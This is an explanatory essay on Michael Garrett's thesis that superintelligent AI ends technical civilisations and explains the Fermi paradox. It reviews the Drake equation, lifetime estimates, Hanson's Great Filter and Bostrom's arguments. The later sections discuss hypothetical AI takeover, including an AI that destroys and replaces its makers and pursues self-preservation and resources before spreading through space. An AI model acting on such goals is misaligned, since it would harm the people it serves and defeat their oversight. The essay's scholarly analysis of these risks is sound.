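# Michael Garrett's AI Great Filter thesis and the arguments that came before it

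## How long civilisations last: the question in SETI since 1961

In 2024 the radio astronomer Michael Garrett argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence, may end almost every technical civilisation within 100 to 200 years. If civilisations were that short-lived, very few would exist at any one time, and Garrett offered this as a possible reason why astronomers have found no sign of any.

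The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is mostly a search for artificial radio or optical signals from other stars. More broadly, it covers any observable sign of technology, called a technosignature, such as waste heat from very large structures. Astronomers have been looking since 1960 and have found nothing. This absence, in a Galaxy where one might expect many civilisations, is called the Great Silence, or the Fermi paradox, after a remark by the physicist Enrico Fermi in 1950. The paradox includes both the lack of detected signals and the fact that nobody from another star appears to have settled here, although a long-lived civilisation would have had ample time to do so. Short lifetimes readily explain the lack of signals, but they explain the lack of settlers only if hardly any civilisation, anywhere, lasts long enough to set out.

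### The Drake equation

Estimates of how many civilisations to expect usually start from a formula by the radio astronomer Frank Drake:

N = R\* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilisations in our Galaxy now detectable by radio, and L is the average number of years a civilisation's communications remain detectable. In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, Carl Sagan (1963) estimated the other six factors but warned that all six were poorly known.

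| Factor | Meaning | Sagan's value | Sagan's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R\* | New stars per year, averaged over the Galaxy's age | 10 | About 100 billion stars in about 10 billion years |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 1 | Most stars rotate slowly, as if they had passed their spin to a planet-forming cloud |
| ne | Planets per system suited to the origin of life | 1 | Two in the solar system (Earth and Mars), halved because about half of all stars have stellar companions |
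| fl | Share of those planets on which life arises | 1 | Life appeared very early on Earth |
| fi | Share of those on which tool-using intelligence evolves | 0.1 | High survival value, but it arose in only one line on Earth, and late |
| fc | Share of those that produce a technical civilisation | 0.1 | The same reasoning |

The factors before L multiply to give the number of new communicating civilisations per year. With Sagan's values, this is 0.1, or one every ten years. Multiplying this rate by L, the average time a civilisation keeps communicating, gives the number present at any one time. In the same way, a town with 100 births a year, an average lifespan of 80 years and no migration has about 8,000 inhabitants. The rule holds as long as the birth rate has been steady for much longer than a typical lifetime.

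If one new civilisation appears each year, N equals L. An average of 150 years would mean 150 civilisations among some 200 billion stars, and an average of 10 million years would mean 10 million. L is how long a civilisation stays detectable, so one that gives up radio drops out of N even if it survives.

### Green Bank and Sagan's two lifetimes

Drake's method was a main topic of a conference in November 1961 at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia. The attendees included Drake, Sagan, the physicist Philip Morrison and the astronomer Otto Struve. They did not agree on a value for N. By Sagan's account, their estimates of N started at 10,000, and their estimates of the distance to the nearest advanced civilisation ranged from ten light years to several thousand.

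Self-destruction was part of the discussion from the beginning. Sagan pointed out that even Earth did not provide a known value for L, since humanity had acquired the necessary antennas only a few years earlier, and he thought it quite possible that Earth's own L would be a few decades. At one extreme, he wrote, civilisations might destroy themselves soon after learning to communicate, in which case L is under 100 years and the Galaxy holds fewer than ten of them. At the other, they might learn to live with themselves, and then L could exceed 100 million years and the Galaxy would hold more than 10 million. Sagan supposed that a society that survives its first century of communication is unlikely to destroy itself later, and that its technology should let it survive geological upheaval and perhaps even the death of its sun.

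Sagan then guessed that at least a few per cent of civilisations become long-lived. That would make the average lifetime of all civilisations about 10 million years, N about a million, and the distance to the nearest neighbour several hundred light years. No observation supported the guess, and Sagan invited readers to be sceptical and change the figures as they saw fit.

L is a mean, so a few very long-lived civilisations can dominate it. If 999 civilisations in 1,000 last 150 years and the remaining one lasts 10 million, the average is about 10,000 years, even though almost all of them lasted only 150. Even one 10-million-year civilisation in 100,000 would add 100 years to L. Any estimate of L as low as 100 or 200 years for the whole Galaxy, including Garrett's, therefore requires a cause of death that almost no civilisation escapes.

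### Von Hoerner: destruction, degeneration, boredom

The pessimist Sagan had in mind was Sebastian von Hoerner, a German astrophysicist who moved to Green Bank in 1962. In *Science* in December 1961, von Hoerner traced scientific and technical progress on Earth to two drives, the struggle for domination and the desire for an easy life, which he thought led to destruction and degeneration respectively. He listed four ways for a technical civilisation to end: the destruction of all life on its planet, the destruction of its intelligent beings alone, mental or physical degeneration, and a loss of interest in science. He estimated that such civilisations last 6,500 years on average. With Sagan's figure for how often civilisations arise, that would give 650 in the Galaxy, compared with Sagan's million.

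Von Hoerner also estimated that the civilisation we are most likely to contact first would be about 12,000 years old. That is older than the average lifespan because long-lived civilisations make up a disproportionate share of those existing at any moment. He thought the first messages between stars would largely concern how to avoid self-destruction. Sagan built on this idea, noting that L would then depend on N, because civilisations would survive longer in a Galaxy with more of them.

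His figure did not stay put. Twelve years later, von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, used an L of 100,000 years and called it "a free guess". He took 1 per cent of stars to have a habitable planet, so that the nearest lies about 15 light years away, and assumed that each such planet has one technical period. The distance to the nearest technical civilisation is then

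D = 15 light years × (T/L)^(1/3)

where T, about 5 billion years, is the time since intelligence first appeared around the oldest stars. An L of 100,000 years gives about 500 light years and 40,000 civilisations. The cube root comes from spreading neighbours through three dimensions, and it makes the distance forgiving: L has to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 before D is wrong by a factor of ten. N has no such protection and moves in direct proportion to L.

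The same article offered four answers to the question "Where is everybody?" Life and intelligence may be very rare. A species may stay interested in technology only briefly. Science and technology may cause crises, including self-destruction. Or signs of other civilisations may exist, but astronomers have not looked for them or have not understood them. Loss of interest and crises would both shorten L.

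In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, von Hoerner (1975) discussed at length three crises that he thought most emerging civilisations would naturally face: overpopulation, self-destruction and, later, genetic degeneration. His case for overpopulation was that the growth rate of the human population had risen in step with the population itself for 2,000 years. A quantity that grows in this way reaches infinity at a finite date, which he calculated as 2026. He expected something drastic to break the trend within a few decades, by great effort or through great suffering. It is now 2026, and growth is well below the 2 per cent of 1972, mostly because families have gradually become smaller. This is a reason for caution about predicting the fate of all civilisations from the present trend of one.

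Von Hoerner thought a civilisation that survived all three crises might have had to regiment itself so thoroughly that it stagnated permanently, and a stagnant civilisation neither signals nor travels. In *von Hoerner on SETI*, an interview with Mirjana Gearhart published in 1979, he said that civilisations may either blow themselves up or stagnate, with little in between. He found theories of universal self-destruction attractive, but he also saw a problem with expecting every civilisation to end in one of these two ways. The Galaxy has perhaps a billion habitable planets, and a wave of settlement could have started from any of them some 4 billion years ago. He could not see why the rule should hold without "an exception or two in a billion of cases".

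### Nuclear war as the cause

One version of the argument has the same form as Garrett's, with nuclear war in place of AI. In this version, intelligent life has probably evolved throughout the Galaxy, but aggressive instincts drive technological civilisations to destroy themselves within 100 to 1,000 years. Too few would then exist at the same time for a search to have a real chance of finding one. Civilisations would have to last about a million years for radio searches to succeed. The outcome of SETI would therefore be evidence about humanity's prospects under the threat of nuclear war.

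By von Hoerner's 1973 formula, the Galaxy holds 400,000 civilisations if L is a million years, and the nearest is about 250 light years away. If L is 1,000 years, there are 400, or one for every 500 million stars, typically at least 2,500 light years apart. A question and its answer would then take at least 5,000 years, or five times as long as either civilisation lasts. If L is 100 years, the number falls to 40.

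The argument that short-lived civilisations would leave the Galaxy silent is sound, but inferring short lives from silence is much weaker, because a Galaxy in which life or intelligence hardly ever arises would be just as quiet. The economist Robin Hanson later built the idea of the Great Filter around this ambiguity. The premise about instinct is no firmer, since it assumes that every intelligent species shares a trait observed in only one.

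Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, replaced instinct with a record of incidents. The method multiplies the yearly rate of nuclear close calls by the chance that a close call escalates to a full exchange. Alfano counted seven qualifying incidents between 1950 and 1991, among them the Cuban missile crisis and the false alarm of 1983 that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to act on. Because secrecy hides some incidents, the count has to be corrected upwards by a guess at the share that is publicly known. The calculation then runs:

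| Assumptions | Share of incidents known | Chance of escalation | Yearly risk | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 60% | 0.4% | 0.11% | 609 years |
| Moderate | 50% | 1.1% | 0.38% | 184 years |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 3% | 1.6% | 45 years |

All three rows use the same seven incidents, so the difference between 45 and 609 years comes entirely from the two columns of assumed values. Alfano therefore describes the work as scenario analysis rather than statistical estimation. The figures also assume that Cold War conditions continue indefinitely, although the risk in the model is about three to ten times lower after 1991. They measure the time to a nuclear exchange, but L requires a civilisation to be silenced for good, and Alfano leaves open whether an exchange would do that.

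### Estimates from history and from biotechnology

In 2002 the science writer Michael Shermer tried to estimate L, the lifetime term in the Drake equation, from the historical record. He found that sixty past civilisations, including ancient dynasties and empires, lasted about 420 years on average, and that the 28 that arose after the fall of Rome averaged about 304. These figures come from real data, but they measure how long societies lasted rather than how long their technology did. When the western Roman empire collapsed, its successors kept ironworking, writing and much else, and later societies built on them. If a state with radio telescopes fell tomorrow and its neighbours kept theirs running, an observer on another star would notice no gap. L ends only when the technology is lost across the whole planet, which did not happen in any of Shermer's sixty cases.

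A planet-wide end is the subject of Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. John Sotos, a physician, starts from the observation that the power to end civilisation has so far rested with very few people, and that biotechnology could put it in the hands of thousands or millions. The model has two parameters. E is the number of people (or groups, or states) who possess the means, and P is the chance per year that any one of them uses it, by design or by accident. They act independently, and the first use is always fatal. The probability that the civilisation is still communicating after y years is

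C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

If a million people have the means to end a civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, the yearly risk, E × P, is 0.001. The civilisation's chance of survival falls to one half after about 0.7/(E × P), or 700 years. Its mean lifetime, which is the figure the Drake equation needs, is 1/(E × P), or 1,000 years. The cumulative risk reaches 1 per cent in ten years.

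To get a rough idea of E, Sotos searched PubMed, the database of biomedical literature, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.5 million distinct author names, roughly 180,000 of them on at least five articles. These figures indicate how many people might one day have the skill; far fewer actually engineer organisms. There is no comparable source for P. Sotos considers one in a billion optimistic, but no one can check that estimate.

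After 56,000 years, eighty times the median lifespan, only one civilisation in 10^24 would remain, and 10^24 is roughly the number of stars in the visible universe. On these numbers, even a modest yearly risk would leave almost no civilisations, provided that it never declined. Sagan, by contrast, expected the danger to fade after the first century. Sotos replies that defences tend to lag behind attacks and have to reach a whole population in time. He adds that if living things can be attacked in a million ways, each needing a year's work to counter, the exposure lasts a million years.

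Even so, the tail depends on every civilisation having the same E and P. If 1 per cent of them cut their yearly risk from one in a thousand to one in a million, about 95 per cent of that group would still be communicating after 56,000 years. Nearly one civilisation in a hundred would then survive, instead of one in 10^24. Sotos considers variation among individuals within a civilisation, which lowers the odds of survival because a single determined person is enough to end it. Variation between civilisations has the opposite effect, and again allows for von Hoerner's exception or two.

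Sotos's formula applies whatever the weapon, and Sotos would include in E a machine intelligence that had the means to end its civilisation. Sotos suggests that in a society of networked machines, epidemic malware could do what the virus does, perhaps more easily, because software is likely to vary less than organisms do.

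## Hanson's Great Filter and Bostrom's hope for a lifeless Mars

In *The Great Filter*, an online essay he first wrote in 1996, Robin Hanson (1998) gave that name to whatever makes dead matter extremely unlikely to lead to life that spreads visibly through space. The filter could work by making civilisations rare or by making them short-lived. Humanity has already come part of the way from dead matter to such life, and Hanson wanted to know how much of the filter still lies ahead.

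### The absence of settlers

Hanson started from the observation that life on Earth has moved into every habitat it could reach. This takes only a few individuals willing to try. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, European states explored instead. Hanson likewise expected some of our descendants to leave for space, even if most prefer to stay at home, unless a central authority can stop them all.

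Distance would not delay a spacefaring civilization for long. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a spacecraft that lands on a planet or asteroid, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them on. He estimated that such probes could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light. At a hundredth, they might need 20 million years, still very short compared with the billions of years that intelligent life took to evolve on Earth.

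Settlers would also leave traces. Solar collectors around a star would change its light, and a more advanced society might take whole stars apart. Yet the asteroid belt, Jupiter and the Sun look untouched, and astronomers can explain nearby stars and other galaxies by natural processes. Hanson put the number of stars we can see at about 10^22 (Sotos's figure was a hundred times higher) and concluded that none has produced an expansion that started early enough for us to notice.

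The absence of any sign of expansion is stronger evidence than the absence of radio signals. A radio search covers a limited number of stars, and it can miss a civilisation that never transmits or that fell silent long ago. An expansion would leave lasting marks, and a single civilisation at any time in the past would have been enough to start one. Some astronomers object that there is no paradox to explain because the search has barely begun. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, reply that we would have detected a wave of colonisation by now, however few stars we have searched for radio signals.

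The argument depends on expansion being both possible and visible. Hanson conceded that travel between stars might be effectively impossible, even for machines, in which case humanity would have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of reaching other stars. Wilman and colleagues suggest that any lasting civilisation may have to hold its population and energy use steady, so it might never build anything large enough for us to see.

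### Early and late filters

Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to visible expansion into space: the right star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple single cells, complex single cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and the expansion itself. Biologists have plausible accounts of the past steps, and technological optimists have one of the last. If all these accounts were right, we should see signs of other civilizations. We see none, so at least one step must be far harder than it appears.

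If the hard step lies before our present stage, the filter is early, and humanity has already passed it. If it lies after, the filter is late, and almost every civilisation that reaches our stage fails to get further. The easier the past steps were, the more of the filter must lie ahead. Astronomers should also see different things in the two cases. Wilman and colleagues point out that if the filter is late and close to our own stage, signs of life should be common on other planets and signs of technology rare or absent.

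Hanson showed that we cannot judge how hard the past steps were by how long they took. His result applies to steps that proceed by trial and error, where failing today hardly affects the chance of success tomorrow. Suppose you have one hour to pick five locks in order, each by trying combinations at random. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial.

| Lock | Usual average time | Average time in the rare cases when all five open within the hour |
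|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |

You would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. In those successes, only the easy locks take roughly their usual times. The fifth lock takes no longer than the fourth, although it is ten times harder, and on average 0.24 hours are left at the end. A lock that usually takes ten or 100 hours is about as likely to open in any one minute of the hour as in any other, so the harder lock makes success rarer but does not change how the time divides up in the cases that succeed.

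On Earth, the hour stands for the period in which the planet is habitable. Every observer lives on a planet where all the steps succeeded, so life could have appeared early here even if its origin was extraordinarily improbable. An early start is equally consistent with an easy origin and an improbable one, which undercuts Sagan's use of it as a reason to assume that life arises on every suitable planet.

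The model predicts that major innovations should be spaced roughly evenly in the fossil record. Hanson found about five comparable intervals, though they ranged from about half a billion to 2 billion years, and he warned that environmental changes such as the rise of oxygen may have determined when some of the innovations occurred. He settled on seven to nine hard steps of about 0.3 billion years each. He then added two other steps to nine biological ones: getting the right planet around the right star, and humanity not destroying itself soon. If each of the eleven cuts the odds by a factor of 100 on average, the total is 100^11, or 10^22, which matches the number of stars. A factor of 100 means a biological step would usually take about 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

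If the filter divided evenly, which Hanson did not claim, humanity would have about one chance in a hundred of getting through the last step, even with ten-elevenths of the filter behind it. Hanson (2010) later made the point more generally in *Beware Future Filters*, arguing that if even a tenth of the filter lies ahead, measured in powers of ten, our chance of starting a visible expansion is below 1 per cent.

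### Why Hanson looked to biology

Hanson placed most of the filter in the evolution of life and intelligence, the steps he thought we understand least. He was sceptical of astronomers who placed it in society, such as Sagan and William Newman, who had argued that civilisations either destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or lose their aggression and territoriality so completely that they never spread. Hanson replied that such an outcome could explain much of the filter only if it followed very reliably from situations like ours, and that the astronomers had given no reason to expect that.

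The size of the filter makes this a hard test to pass. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even that would account for only six of the 22 powers of ten, leaving sixteen to be explained by something else. A late cause of death can therefore be terrible news for humanity and still explain only a small part of why we see no other civilizations.

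In the essay, Hanson treats machine intelligence as a way through the filter. He thought that self-copying, spacefaring machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram might be possible within a few centuries, and that they would colonise space quickly. This possibility also means that an ecological disaster could explain the filter only if it struck before a civilisation could leave its biology behind, by building artificial minds or copying its own into computers. The dangers he named were nuclear war, ecological and social collapse, and physics experiments that might destroy the world.

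### Bostrom's argument about Mars

Hanson had already noted that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news. Bostrom made this the central point of two essays for a general audience. He wrote the first, *In the Great Silence there is Great Hope* (2007), for BBC Radio 3, and said in it that he hoped space probes would find Mars completely sterile. His 2008 essay developed the argument.

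If life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the Galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the filter. Finding bacteria on Mars would still leave the later steps of evolution as possible filters. Many-celled organisms would leave fewer, and the fossil of something like a vertebrate would mean that most of the filter very probably lies ahead of us. Bostrom called the discovery of such a fossil "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

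If the whole filter sits at one of Hanson's nine steps, each equally likely, the chance that it lies ahead is one in nine. Bacteria that arose independently on Mars would rule out two steps and raise the chance to one in seven. Fossils of complex animals would rule out three more and raise it to one in four. The remaining past steps would be the star system, which Mars shares with Earth, and the steps to tool users and to technical civilisation. Bostrom's "very great" probability requires believing that those steps are easy. He did regard the last stretch of human evolution as a weak candidate for the filter, because it went quickly.

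Bostrom also answered the objection that it would be an amazing coincidence if intelligence had arisen only on Earth. Whether intelligent life is common or rare, all observers find themselves on a planet where it arose, so our own existence does not show that it is common.

Bostrom then argued that a late filter would have to cause extinction or a permanent loss of potential. A collapse like that of Rome or the Maya would not be enough, because a delay of a thousand years makes no difference when some planets are billions of years older than Earth. A species on one of those planets could have collapsed a thousand times and still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are also poor candidates, because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them.

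That left technology as the likeliest source. Bostrom's hypothetical filter is a technology that meets two conditions:

- Virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations eventually discover it.
- Its discovery leads almost universally to existential disaster.

Bostrom's list of existential risks includes nuclear war, an engineered superbug, a permanent totalitarian regime and "superintelligent general artificial intelligence with destructive goals". The idea that superintelligence could be a late filter was therefore in print 16 years before Garrett's paper, though Bostrom did not argue that any item on the list meets both conditions. His 2007 radio essay mentions AI only as a technology for spreading through space. In 2008 he presented it both as an existential risk and as the controller of self-copying probes, but did not discuss what would happen if the destructive AI also colonised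 space.

### How much the silence says about the future

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that an empty sky seems surprising only because people multiply single best guesses in the Drake equation as if each were certain. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Taking the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, or about 100 inhabited systems in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then about 10^-44. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves 21 per cent of galaxies empty, because a few low draws together can make life very rare.

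The real factors are far less certain than that. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life arises vary over hundreds of powers of ten, since nobody knows the chemistry, and let L range from 100 years to 10 billion. The average number of civilisations in the Galaxy came out at 27 million, yet the chance that we are alone in it was 52 per cent. They then calculated how different kinds of evidence should change these figures:

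| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median share of suitable planets with life | Median L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million years |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
| None within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 in a million | 450,000 years |
| No other galaxy with most of its starlight in use | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^-19 | 900,000 years |
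| No settlers in our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^-38 | 1 million years |

The second and last rows quantify the difference between a failed search of nearby stars and Hanson's evidence. The last two columns bear on Bostrom's fear. Evidence of absence lowers the estimate of every factor but lowers the most uncertain ones most, so the estimate for life drops sharply while L never falls by much more than half. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

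In the last row, however, L could not have changed, because the formula for settlement uses the rate at which civilisations arise and does not include how long each one lasts. It therefore cannot reflect a disaster that kills them before they set out. The case for leaving L unchanged rests on the weaker evidence in the other rows and on the general rule about uncertain factors. Sandberg and colleagues also say that the conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven powers of ten. Sandberg's plain-language summary points out that an early filter would not make humanity safe and would only mean that the silence is no reason for extra alarm.

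The essay *SIA doomsday* concludes the opposite, that most of the filter is probably ahead. It relies on the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning about one's own existence that favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. More civilisations reach our stage if the filter is late than if it is early, so the rule favours a late filter. Bostrom's reply about coincidence treats our existence as equally expected whether the filter is early or late, and philosophers have not settled which approach is right.

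### What Perseverance has found

Evidence from Mars could narrow the uncertainty on which Sandberg and colleagues rely. In September 2025 NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had found potential biosignatures in a sample drilled from Cheyava Falls, a rock in an ancient riverbed. Potential biosignatures are substances or structures that might have a biological origin but need further study. The sample's minerals lie in patterns that suggest chemical reactions between iron and sulphur. In a statement quoted by Discover, the geologist Michael Tice explained that similar patterns sometimes form on Earth where microbes eat organic matter and "breathe" rust and sulphate.

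In June 2026 researchers reported large, complex carbon molecules in Cheyava Falls and in a second mudstone at the same outcrop. According to Eos' *Perseverance Spots Organic Matter on Mars*, such molecules occur in and around microbial fossils on Earth, but hot water acting on rock also produces them, and meteorites carry them. Adrian Broz, a co-author of the study, said that determining the molecules' origin would ultimately require bringing a sample back to Earth.

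The sample would give Bostrom little cause for alarm yet. Even if it contains traces of microbes, they would be bad news only if they were unrelated to life on Earth. Hanson, writing soon after a disputed report of microbial traces in a Martian meteorite, noted that if life had spread from one planet to the other, we would know little more than before. Proof of a separate origin would be the mildest kind of bad news on Bostrom's argument, since it would eliminate only the first biological steps as candidates for the filter. An early filter could still lie in a later step, such as the evolution of intelligence, which Sandberg considers perhaps as uncertain as the origin of life.

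### Whether precautions could help

Hanson thought that a warning of a late filter might at least help humanity improve its chances. Carl Shulman (2012) saw a difficulty with this in *Future Filter Fatalism*. He recalled a story philosophers use about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned all along to find him. Similarly, if nearly all civilisations at our stage fail, then whatever they commonly try does not work, and our adopting a precaution is evidence that others adopted it too and failed.

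If one civilisation in a million survives and one in ten tries a certain precaution, the precaution can work for at most one in 100,000 of those that try it. A precaution could offer an even chance of survival only if no more than two civilisations in a million tried it. Shulman allowed that a precaution might raise our chances while leaving failure almost certain, and that one open to us only through a bizarre fluke might do better. He thought knowing about the Great Filter was too common an achievement to count as such a fluke.

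*The Great Filter isn't magic either* replies that the filter is ordinary evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. Overcoming odds of a million to one takes only 20 bits of information, since each bit doubles the odds and 2^20 is about a million. Many civilisations may know about the filter, but getting powerful people to act on it looks hard, and a civilisation that managed it would have some reason to think itself unusual. No one can say how unusual, because there is no other civilisation to compare it with.

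## AI as the cause of the silence: earlier proposals and the main objection

AI could end humanity and still not explain the Great Silence. To explain the silence, it would have to stop almost every civilisation and leave nothing visible behind, including itself. Even a disaster that few civilisations survive would account for only a small part of the filter, as Hanson reckoned for nuclear war.

### Hawking and Joy on the danger to humanity

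The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known warning about AI's threat to humanity in an interview on 2 December 2014, reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans could not compete because they evolve slowly. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that he expected humans to stay in charge of the technology for a good while. Neither mentioned other civilisations.

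In the lecture *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) asked why the Galaxy is not "crawling with self designing mechanical or biological life forms". He considered self-destruction, but the dangers he listed were nuclear war, an engineered virus and an unstable greenhouse effect. He thought self-copying machines, of the kind Bostrom later described, would be the easiest way to reach other stars, since engineers could build them to survive the journey. He came closest to blaming AI for the silence when he added that an era of self-redesign might be unstable and that life might destroy itself in it. But that remark covers redesigned organisms as much as machines, and he did not return to it in the 2014 interview.

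The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, later paired Hawking's warning about AI with his 2010 warning that a more advanced alien civilisation would probably destroy us. Both warnings concern what might happen to humanity, not why we have met no other civilisations. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, had also warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species.

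### Proposals before Garrett

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) cites two earlier works for the idea that AI is a Great Filter and that it explains the Fermi paradox, but only one of them contains that idea.

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, asked why we might fail to notice a non-human intelligence that is transmitting in our region of space, neither hiding nor trying to reach us. His main answer, in *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2021), is compression, which shortens a message by removing its patterns. A sender can replace a thousand zeros with a brief instruction to write a thousand zeros. The shortest possible version, whose length computer scientists call the message's Kolmogorov complexity, has no pattern left to remove.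 Random noise has none either, so a listener without the right decoder could not tell the two apart.

Bennett discusses AI mainly as a problem of control on Earth. A superintelligent AI would represent the world in a highly compressed form, and people might be unable to follow its reasoning for the same reason they cannot read a compressed signal. Bennett's explanation of the silence does not require any civilisation to end. It could explain why we have found no messages, but not why we have found no settlers. Even a message that looks like noise carries energy, so a telescope could detect it as an unexplained radio source.

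In February 2023, the economist Wim Naudé explicitly suggested that ASI may be a technology that all civilisations eventually discover and that destroys them without exception. This applies Bostrom's two conditions for a late filter directly to ASI. The suggestion appears in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé 2023), a discussion paper for the IZA Institute of Labor Economics that Garrett does not cite. It takes up only a sentence or two, and most of the paper is about the danger that an alien ASI might attack Earth. For that argument, Naudé assumes that ASIs go on to colonise galaxies, perhaps inevitably, but an ASI that did so would not leave the sky silent. Naudé advises humanity to speed up its own AI development, partly for defence.

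Three months later Mark Bailey, of the US National Intelligence University, devoted a full article to the idea, *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), and recommended the opposite, a global moratorium on some forms of AI research. Bailey looked for a cause that strikes too fast for any response, and arrived at AI by elimination. Bailey considered natural disasters too rare, citing an estimate that puts the yearly chance of human extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. The article argues that climate change is slow enough for a species to respond, that nuclear weapons are difficult to build, and that fear of retaliation has restrained the states that have them. Bailey judged that technologies that are hard to control, such as AI, fit best.

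The mechanism Bailey proposes is competition between advanced AI, which Bailey compares to a second intelligent species, and its makers. The precedent is the Neanderthals, who died out after modern humans arrived. The reasons for expecting conflict come from Bostrom. Any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very capable machine need not share ours. And some intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so the machine would probably try to get things that its makers need.

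Bailey's process of elimination goes wrong early, when it sets aside the possibility that life rarely begins on the ground that we should assume Earth is typical. Our own existence does not show that life is common, just as Bostrom pointed out about intelligence. Bailey also supports a late filter with the doomsday argument. You are much more likely to be about the 60 billionth human if 100 billion people will ever live than if 10^18 will, so your birth rank is evidence for the smaller total. Starting from even odds, Bailey calculates that the chance of humanity expanding into space falls to about one in 1,000. But the calculation uses 10^14 where the text has 10^18, and the larger number would make the chance one in 10 million. Bailey acknowledges that philosophers dispute the whole doomsday argument.

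Bailey and Naudé each propose a mechanism, though Naudé gives little detail. Neither they nor Bennett gives a value for L, compares a prediction with SETI survey results, or compares the pace of AI with the pace of space settlement.

### The expansion objection

Bailey goes on to imagine the AI leaving its home planet and moving through space, extinguishing any living competitors that make themselves known. But an AI that travels the Galaxy is just the kind of visible, spreading thing whose absence needs explaining. The objection runs as follows:

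1. An AI that could destroy and replace its makers would survive them.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and matter, so the AI would probably spread to other stars. It would find this easier than living beings do.
3. If many civilisations had built such AIs, at least one would have spread far enough for us to see it, or would have taken over the solar system before humans evolved.
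4. We see nothing of the kind, and we exist.
5. So either very few civilisations ever built such an AI, in which case something else is the filter, or AIs do not spread visibly.

Katja Grace set out most of this reasoning in *SIA says AI is no big threat* (2010). Hanson made the same point in parentheses in a blog post, writing that the disaster ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". That remark was the starting point for *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post about unfriendly AI (UFAI) on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk.

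The post argues that if most of the filter lies ahead, many civilisations have reached our stage without producing an expanding AI, so something else must usually stop them. But if an expanding AI is the main danger at our stage, few civilisations can have got this far, and most of the filter lies behind us. A commenter associated with the Singularity Institute, which worked mainly on understanding and reducing the risk from AI, replied that people there had always thought unfriendly AI made the silence harder to explain. They feared AI for other reasons and did not count the silence as evidence.

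Stuart Armstrong argued in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014) that the filter must strike before a civilisation can build an AI, because an AI could easily colonise the universe. If AI is easy to build, humanity is already close to building it, so the filter must lie in our past. Progress since 2014 has made it look much less likely that AI is very hard to build, which on Armstrong's reasoning strengthens the case for an early filter.

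The argument depends heavily on the word "easily". One commenter cited an estimate that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every reachable galaxy, with 40-fold redundancy. Another pointed out that this equals about 15 billion years of humanity's present energy use, and that only star-scale engineering could collect it. Reaching the rest of our own Galaxy would take far less energy.

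### What Grace's stronger conclusion needs

Grace also argued that humanity is unlikely to build an expanding AI. This argument relies on the self-indication assumption, which Grace had also used in *SIA doomsday* and which gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers in our position. If we are about to set off an AI explosion that remakes the reachable universe, we must be the first in our region to get this far, because an earlier explosion would have remade our surroundings. If we are not about to set one off, many civilisations may have reached our stage. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and a million civilisations reach our stage under the second, the assumption makes the second a million times more probable.

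Under a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, each of us should reason as if drawn at random from all observers in some class. If the class includes AIs, an explosion again looks very unlikely, because it would make almost all observers AIs, and we are not AIs. If the class excludes AIs, the doomsday argument makes an explosion very likely, because an explosion would keep the number of humans small. Grace's reassurance about AI therefore depends on a disputed rule and a choice of class, while the claim that an expanding AI cannot cause the silence depends on neither.

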